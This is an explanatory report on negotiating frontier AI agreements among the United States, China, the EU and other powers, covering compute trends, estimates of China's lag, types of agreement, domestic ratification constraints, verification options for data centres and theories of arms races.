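# Negotiating frontier AI agreements among great powers and regional blocs

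## Frontier AI, the powers that build it and the kinds of agreement between them

Frontier AI agreements are arrangements between governments about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and their development. Their advocates draw on older agreements over dangerous technologies, above all nuclear ones. But a few private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the models, and the governments that would have to set limits compete over the same technology. As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limits frontier development. The two have promised to talk and to set up an incident channel through which each government can warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack.

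### What a frontier model is, and why building one is hard to hide

"Frontier" is a relative term, because a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses it for general models that are the largest yet in training compute and that may threaten national security. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thinks another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030, with tens of millions of top-end chips drawing about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

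The chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so developers (the companies that train frontier models) pack them into a few very large sites. Governments can look for these sites, which need land, power lines and cooling. They can also withhold chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters. He argues that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies.

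All this assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that capability keeps following training compute, and later data give some reason to doubt that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is a fifth of GPT-4's figure, yet the model scores 145 on Epoch's general capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The estimate is also less than a twentieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield describes as the emerging trigger for extra government scrutiny. Developers also now do much of their work after the main training run. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, relays an estimate that this later stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Compute still seems a good guide to who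 can lead, but it is less useful for identifying dangerous models, so an agreement that monitored only for single enormous training runs would miss a good deal.

### Who builds frontier models

Epoch finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly led, though Meta and xAI also compete. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides China's developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Most Chinese developers make their best models "open-weight", which means they publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download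 and run the model. The leading American models are mostly "closed".

A great power here is a state whose refusal would defeat a frontier AI agreement or deprive it of most of its effect. The United States and China clearly qualify. A middle power does not lead frontier development but has something the leaders need. The Netherlands is the standard example, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Regional blocs are groups of states that coordinate positions or make common rules. The European Union can pass laws that bind its members and the foreign companies that sell there, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, mostly coordinates. The EU's bargaining weight comes mainly from its market. It has its own developer in France's Mistral, but Mistral's model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch's index, below the 139 of DeepSeek's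 R1 from that January.

### How far China trails

The size of the American lead matters to a negotiator because it limits what Washington thinks it can safely give up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that Qian quotes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Published estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch combines many test scores into one index. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, reports a later Epoch comparison.

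| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models on a general index, from 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models in five domains, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking skills only, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models of any country, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
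| Tom's Hardware, relaying Epoch | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Each row gives the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a follower that matches it. This lag changes in jumps. In July 2025 an Alibaba model reached 145 on Epoch AI's index, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144. Chinese models released that September, November and December also scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. A diplomat briefed in July would therefore have been given a quite different lag from one briefed in December. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek's December model spans six points, which equals around five months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI estimates the frontier is advancing.

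CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* gets a capability θᵢ, each task *j* gets a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out close to GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks level with American models about two months old. CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more weight, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included unpublished ones, which developers could not easily have trained on.

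The British figure is narrower, and AISI warns against drawing inferences from it about other abilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and one nearly seven months older on a simulated attack against a company network. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. Although the lag has shortened, the difference in ability can still be large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model than GLM-5.2, reached step 17 of 32 on average in the same simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models improved sharply during those months, as American models did in April 2026.

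Other figures are harder to use. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison of scores on one test, 81.1 against 83.4, which does not measure the gap in time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June Stanford's AI Index suggested China had largely erased the American advantage, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months. President Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

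Trump's number is higher than any in the table, but the table probably does understate the lead. It dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for this. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in compute alone should give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, a slower American frontier would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less to copy. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, as ChinaTalk concedes, but how much China's position depends on American work is the right question for a negotiator. In *"How many months are Chinese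 models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also separate what China could build with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, and ask what the gap would become during a slowdown.

It is unclear whether a better estimate of the US lead over China would change minds. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, a wider lead would not necessarily make the United States more willing to sign an agreement. China worries that a freeze agreed today would keep it in second place.

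### Five kinds of agreement

Agreements differ greatly in strength. The weakest is the political commitment, a public promise between governments with no legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government can abandon such a text by ignoring it, and the most it risks is its reputation. The incident channel of September 2026 seems to be only a political commitment so far. The White House announced it in a fact sheet, and according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it remains unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

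An executive agreement binds the United States in international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds vote of the Senate that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. An example is the US–China agreement on science and technology, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. It commits the two governments to a framework for joint research. Such an agreement can be made quickly, but it can end about as quickly. The two governments let this one lapse in August 2024, then revived it that December for five years. A later president can generally withdraw from an executive agreement unilaterally, after giving whatever notice its terms require.

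Treaties bind the states that ratify them, but ratification is slow. The US Senate has a role in approving treaties but is not guaranteed one in leaving them, and George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Leaving is legally easy, requiring only three months' notice and a statement of reasons, and North Korea announced its exit in 2003. Most members stay because of what they would lose by leaving. Belfield proposes a similar incentive in a treaty on chips, under which only states with a certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced ones.

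Some treaties create an organisation. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 1957, set up a body with a staff, a budget and a governing board. Members must contribute to its budget, but its inspectors enter a country under separate agreements with that country. Any member may withdraw, as North Korea did in 1994, but the agency continues without it, which makes this kind of agreement more durable than a promise alone.

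A technical standard is a specification that experts from industry and national standards bodies write together. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It is voluntary, so a company can drop it at will unless a law, a public buyer or a contract requires compliance, in which case dropping it would mean losing the business.

Nearly all cross-regional agreements between governments on AI fall at the soft end of this range. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that many companies and civil society groups attend the meetings, but states keep the final say over the agenda, the negotiations and how these soft commitments are carried out.

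### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The main steps so far, with the 2026 leaders' meetings as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives them:

- November 2023: the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, issues its declaration.
- May 2024: sixteen developers make voluntary safety pledges at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
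- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, and the Council of Europe opens a treaty on AI for signature.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: the United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
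- August 2025: the UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit in the Bletchley series.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: they agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- November 2026: they meet again in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation on AI.

The last two entries show the central difficulty, which is that the states with the most power to make rules are competing over what those rules would limit. On the weekend of the September agreement, Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*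 (2026). After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, summarised in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said that the United States would restrict chip sales to China.

Neither government builds the models itself. The developers cannot be party to a treaty, and they know more about their systems than any ministry does. Belfield writes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it. A state can compel companies on its own territory, and it can try to keep chips from those that refuse. It has much less control over a model whose weights are already public. AISI points out that nobody can recall such a model or keep its safeguards in place. A promise from Beijing could therefore cover DeepSeek's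 next release but not the copies of V4 Pro already on private machines.

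## Finding out what each power wants and can promise

A government can bind its developers only to promises it has the power to make. Heads of state have announced deals that their legislatures then rejected or their successors abandoned. A negotiator therefore has to find out what each power wants, what it refuses, and who within it can block a deal.

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam treats a negotiation as a game on two levels. The negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to get the result accepted at home by a legislature, a ruling party, an army or anyone else with the power to block it. Putnam calls the set of deals that would pass at home on a yes-or-no vote a "win-set". Two states can conclude a deal only if it is in both their win-sets.

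Agreement is more likely when each government has a large win-set, the range of deals it could get approved at home. But a small win-set can help in bargaining, because a negotiator who can show that parliament would reject anything less may win better terms. Every government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its domestic constraints. Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, where it cannot get the deal approved, as when Woodrow Wilson negotiated the League of Nations in 1919 and the US Senate kept the United States out of it.

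### The United States

The American aim has hardly changed since September 2026. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", then posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" that month. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He made the remark about not "putting on brakes" after the visit, and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology and praised self-regulation, according to Mint's *Trump’s AI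 game plan*.

The Trump administration does not seem to mind if companies slow down on their own. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told them to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Trump sounded more open in November, after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. He discussed the defeat in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), where he also said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them. But he would not accept "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any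 form* reports. Frudd (2026) quotes him telling Fox News, after he met Xi, that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd also quotes Trump's announcement the next day of "joint guardrails" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that "We must stay ahead" in the race with China.

Trump's position probably changed less than it seems. He had mentioned guardrails in September, and he refuses to risk the American lead in all of these remarks. His Shenzhen remarks are consistent with the others if he objects to an international authority but not to rules agreed with Beijing. In these remarks, he never named a rule he would accept.

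Even a willing president cannot make every kind of promise alone. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, but rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. An AI treaty would almost certainly need votes from both parties. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress in September as divided and inactive on AI, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. The Democratic victories may change what Congress will pass, but a treaty will still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

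An easier route is for Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first Soviet–American limits on offensive nuclear missiles. Another is an executive agreement, but American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president can oblige the country to limit its "armaments in a militarily significant manner". Nobody has tested whether a frontier model counts as an armament, and a president who wanted to avoid Congress would presumably argue that it does not.

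International commitments that a US president makes without Senate approval are easy to reverse. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Obama's nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, lasted from 2015 until Trump abandoned it in 2018. If the US offered China an executive agreement on AI, Chinese officials would have good reason to assume it would last only until the president left office.

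Domestic law also limits what a government can promise. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty limiting what private developers may train would probably need such a law, unless an existing statute gave the president the power to enforce those limits. The US has little federal AI law to build on. Lautier notes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump's order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, such as California's, in court and asks for a draft of a single federal law to replace them.

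Government departments can also disagree over what to offer. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, but the State, Defense and Energy departments review the applications and can take disputes to the president. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials dissuaded Trump from discussing sales of Nvidia's best chips with Xi in October 2025. That December, Trump approved sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to China. If one department offers a foreign negotiator easier access to chips, the negotiator should find out whether the other departments and the president agree.

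### China

China's stated aim is to keep AI under human control. Xi told his hosts at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good", according to AFP. He had earlier called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese embassy in Washington asked for closer coordination to keep the technology under human control (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen 2026, *Trump*, Reuters). The phrase "human control" commits China to something in the use of weapons, where the two leaders have given it a specific meaning, but it sets almost no limit on how fast anyone may train larger models.

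Beijing rejects arrangements that would slow its own development. Trump claimed in September that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also", and Chinese policy supports his claim on this point. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, gives development and security equal weight and opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI. China has a fraction of American compute, so it would find a common ceiling easier to accept if it came with chips. A pause that left the export controls in place would look to Beijing much like an extension of them.

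China does have guardrails, though Trump has claimed otherwise. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required providers to keep banned content out of services for the Chinese public and to undergo a security assessment if a service could sway public opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. But the 2023 rules exempt developers who do not offer their models to the public, so a limit on training would be nearly as new to Chinese law as to American law.

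Formally, the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones, including any that conflict with existing Chinese law. In practice, the Communist Party leadership decides first, and Xi chairs the party commission on foreign affairs. According to Lautier, Trump said in his *60 Minutes* interview that everything Xi says is law, while his own word is strong but not quite as strong.

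Approval in China is therefore likely to be quick once Xi wants a deal. By Putnam's reasoning, this weakens Chinese negotiators in one respect, since they can't plausibly claim that their parliament will refuse. It also leaves little besides the leadership's interest to hold China to the promise later. Ministries, security agencies and provincial governments have interests in AI too, but outsiders see little of their arguments. So when a Chinese delegation says no, it can be hard to tell whether the refusal comes from Xi or one ministry.

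Small differences between official statements can show whether both sides confirm an agreement. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mint reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using the old term. Anyone who relied on the American fact sheet alone would have recorded an agreement that China did not confirm.

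### The European Union

The EU wants AI to be safe and to respect fundamental rights, under rules that apply equally across its market. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of large models sold there. The EU resists foreign pressure to weaken such laws. In trade talks with the United States in 2025, the European Commission insisted that the EU's digital rules were not up for negotiation.

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes an international agreement. The Commission recommends opening talks, unless the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy, in which case the EU's foreign policy chief does. The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, authorises the talks, names the negotiator and can issue instructions. For AI the negotiator would normally be the Commission. The Council then decides whether to sign the agreement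 and later whether to conclude it. Each decision usually needs the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, but some subjects require unanimity.

The European Parliament must consent to an agreement if it covers matters on which Parliament legislates jointly with the Council, as the two did for the AI Act. In 2012 Parliament used this power to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the EU had already signed. The EU's Court of Justice can also stop a deal. Its 2017 opinion against an agreement to share air passengers' data with Canada forced the two sides to renegotiate.

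When an agreement covers matters that member states have not handed to the EU, they must ratify it too, which can cause long delays. Wallonia's regional parliament held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and several national parliaments had still not ratified it years later, although most of it has applied provisionally since 2017. A frontier AI agreement might avoid such delays, because the EU alone has the power to conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The Commission took this view of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the EU signed in 2024. But the AI Act excludes military uses, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The EU could probably conclude a deal on testing commercial models by itself, while one that covered military models or shared intelligence would need member states' approval.

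Binding law gives European negotiators some bargaining strength. They can promise what the AI Act already requires with little added burden, and say truthfully that they have no power to waive it. The same law limits them when a partner wants a different rule, because changing the Act requires approval from the Parliament and the Council. Change is still possible, and Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) note in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* that European regulatory efforts have recently suffered significant delays. American negotiators who were told in 2025 that the rules were untouchable will have noticed those delays.

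### India, the United Kingdom, Russia and the Gulf states

| Power | Stated aim | What it resists | Who approves a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Wider access to compute, and a say for developing countries | Rules that fix a permanent division between haves and have-nots | The cabinet; Parliament if domestic law must change |
| United Kingdom | Joint testing of frontier models, with close ties to Washington | Broad declarations that say little about national security | Ministers, after 21 sitting days before Parliament; the Commons can keep delaying |
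| Russia | Technological independence, and rules made through the UN | A new treaty limiting autonomous weapons | Both chambers of parliament, then the president |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Advanced chips, and a place as hosts of large data centres | Rules that would cut them off from those chips | The rulers: a council of seven emirs in the UAE, a royal decree in Saudi Arabia |

India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. It would probably object in the same way to a frontier agreement that let the current leaders in AI keep their models. In December 2023, India and Russia were two of only four states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Parliamentary ratification can also be a weak guarantee, since Russia ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in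 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Before Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi together in Shenzhen, Trump had described the likely agenda as nuclear weapons and the war in Iran.

The Gulf rulers can approve a promise faster than any of the other powers, but their ability to keep it depends on Washington, which licenses the American chips in their data centres. The November restriction on remote access limits what several countries may provide to Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). This is a problem for any state that hopes to rent computing power to both American and Chinese companies.

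Research ties give a rough idea of which countries lean towards the United States and which towards China. Using nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021, Gallo and colleagues compared the number of joint papers for each pair of countries with the number expected by chance, given how much each country collaborates overall. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Over the longer period, Britain moved towards the United States and away from China, while Russia and India moved towards China. India's ties with the United States weakened but remained strong. Gallo and colleagues think this polarisation could threaten global regulation. It may, but scientists choose co-authors for reasons that have little to do with treaties, and the data end two years before the Bletchley summit.

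### Whether the three mean the same thing by "safety"

The powers' aims may also be harder to compare than their statements suggest. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China use the same words for different things. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though they do not report how many. For each power, they built a network linking terms that often occur within 15 words or set phrases of each other.

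Their measure of association compares how often terms *x* and *y* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain *x*, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured how many links each term has and how far it is linked to well-connected terms.

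In the European texts, "safety" is most strongly associated with "health" (0.52), and the best-connected terms are procedures such as conformity assessment, in which a company shows that its product meets legal requirements. In the American texts, "safety" is associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34), and the best-connected terms are fields of use such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, is associated with "stability" (0.24), and the best-connected terms concern generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as a part of social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it makes coordination very hard even when governments sincerely want it.

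The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Because the window moves along one word at a time, it catches each isolated mention 15 times. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the American texts, so the finding about American safety appears to rest on a single mention of the word. The same goes for "reliability". "Finance" occurs six times. The European link is much better supported, since "safety" appears in 715 of the 975 windows containing "health", but this may be largely because the AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together. *Anquan* has links to 14 of the 49 other terms in the Chinese network, exactly as many as "safety" has in each of the other two networks, so its number of links does not set it apart as the "super-node" said to hold the Chinese network together. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of the American material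 describes a policy that no longer exists.

A larger corpus might well confirm the general picture, which fits what is known of the three systems, but it still wouldn't show whether a government would sign an agreement. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal, which officials may not follow in practice. The texts also mostly address domestic audiences and were not written as offers to a rival. Governments have often agreed on a limit without agreeing on a concept. American and Soviet negotiators argued for years over which weapons counted as "strategic", and in 1972 they limited missile launchers anyway. The study is of practical use as a warning about translation, because a promise in an English text to cooperate on "AI safety" may also cover the policing of content in the Chinese version.

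### A worked case: foreign inspectors in data centres

Suppose that the United States and China are discussing a limit on training, and that the open question is how much access each will give the other's inspectors. The options run from least to most intrusive:

- 0: each government reports on its own data centres.
- 1: sealed meters on the chips send readings to the other side.
- 2: foreign inspectors visit listed sites after giving notice, and may count chips but not read code.
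- 3: inspectors choose any site at short notice.
- 4: inspectors may also examine code and model weights.

The following positions are invented but not absurd. Enough senators to block a treaty distrust Chinese self-reporting and insist on at least level 2. American developers and intelligence agencies, which also have allies in the Senate, will accept nothing above level 2 on American soil. Each country must grant the same access it receives, so the American win-set contains only level 2. China's leadership fears espionage and accepts only levels 0 and 1, so the two win-sets do not overlap. If the American president signed at level 1 anyway, the Senate would reject the treaty, and Beijing might mistake this involuntary defection for bad faith.

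Either set can change. Senators might settle for level 1 if satellites and intelligence gave them enough confidence in the meter readings. China might accept level 2 in return for chips, which Putnam would call a side-payment. An alarming accident could widen both sets by making the lack of an agreement look worse. If the EU joined at level 2, the Commission could negotiate, but the Parliament would have to consent. The member states would also have to be involved for any site used for defence.

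The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that the American half of this example is realistic. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime". It retreated in 1991, partly because its own agencies and companies did not want foreigners to have such access. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 to 26, on condition that no samples taken in the United States go to foreign laboratories. The implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China ratified the same year and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. Neither country, then, has a fixed rule against foreign inspectors. Data centres are a harder case because their contents are worth more to a rival and much easier to copy.

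### Telling a position from a limit

Governments present most of their demands as unalterable. Some clues help to sort them, though none is reliable alone.

One test of how firm a demand is is whether a leader repeats it to different audiences. Trump has talked about guardrails quite differently to reporters, to fellow leaders and to a television interviewer after a lost election, which suggests room to bargain. But he has told all of them that America must stay ahead. A negotiator would do well to treat that lead as close to non-negotiable for this administration and look for rules that preserve it.

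How easily a demand can change also depends on who would have to act. No American negotiator can trade away the Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties, and nobody in Brussels can waive the European Parliament's consent, but the Council can quickly rewrite the Commission's negotiating instructions. Ordinary laws are harder to change than those instructions but easier than the approval requirements, as the delays to European regulation show. When a delegation says its law forbids something, it is useful to ask which law, and what it took to amend it last time.

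A government's past actions are better evidence of what it wants and will accept than its speeches, particularly when it risked or gave up something by acting. China's acceptance of chemical inspectors is therefore better evidence than a general statement about sovereignty. Washington risked damaging the Shenzhen meeting with its restriction on remote access to chips, which is fairly good evidence that officials care about the restriction. However, Trump's approval of H200 sales shows that he will sometimes allow the sale of chips those officials would rather withhold.

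The easiest way to test whether a stated limit is real is to offer something in exchange for relaxing it. If Beijing refuses inspectors but asks what it would get for accepting them, its refusal was a bargaining position. A delegation that lacks the authority to explore a trade may reject the offer for that reason alone, so it is worth making the same offer to someone closer to the leader before concluding that the limit is real.

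## Deciding how many powers must sign

A deal between the United States and China alone would be the quickest to negotiate, but it would leave out the countries that make the most advanced chips and any country that catches up later. An agreement open to every state would close those gaps, but it would take longer to negotiate and be harder to enforce. International relations scholars have argued about this general problem since the 1960s. More recently, economists and others have modelled how the number of competitors affects a race towards a dangerous technology.

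### Two rivals or several

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argues that two great powers manage their rivalry better than several do. Each knows which state to watch, and neither needs allies to match the other, so the loss of an ally cannot upset the balance. With three or more powers, each has to guess who will side with whom, and each may leave a threat for others to deal with. Waltz thought the miscalculation that tends to occur among several powers was more dangerous than the overreaction that tends to occur between two.

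Karl Deutsch and David Singer had taken the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. With more pairs, a state that quarrels with another over trade is more likely to need its help with something else. Each power also has less attention for any one rival (a quarter on average in a world of five). And when one power builds new weapons, each of the others needs to treat only part of the build-up as a threat to itself, which slows an arms race.

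Historical evidence cannot settle the dispute because the Cold War, the one long bipolar period of modern times, was also the first period with nuclear weapons. Those weapons may explain the peace between the superpowers just as well as bipolarity does.

Both arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to AI. Waltz's depends on two rivals judging each other's strength fairly accurately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. They add that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They have doubts that this would happen over AI, because both leading states have nuclear weapons and officials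 may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but they think it more likely if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Deutsch and Singer's argument needs several powers of similar weight, and only two are at the AI frontier.

Negotiators can choose only how many powers an agreement includes, not how many exist, and the case for small numbers is stronger for that choice. Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), argues that as numbers grow, it becomes harder to find terms that suit everyone, cheating by at least one member becomes more likely, and each member would rather leave punishing cheaters to the others. If each member has an independent 5% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two members and 64% with twenty.

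Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explain in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that to punish cheating, members have to identify the state that cheated, aim their response at that state, and have enough reason to carry it out. All of this is difficult in a large group. If an illegal training run used rented chips in three countries, the other members might not know whom to blame. If they then cut chip sales to the whole region, they would also hurt states that had kept their word. Oye's remedy is to cooperate in smaller groups, although this can harm the states left out. Axelrod and Keohane put more hope in institutions that collect information and define what counts as a breach.

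### When states compare their gains

A government may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits a rival more. International relations scholars call this the problem of relative gains, and it is worst when a deal involves only two states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a simple version of how advocates of a race see the choice. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task as well as the most competent people.) If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But if each state counts only its gain minus its rival's, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both worth 0, so the states no longer have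 a reason to cooperate.

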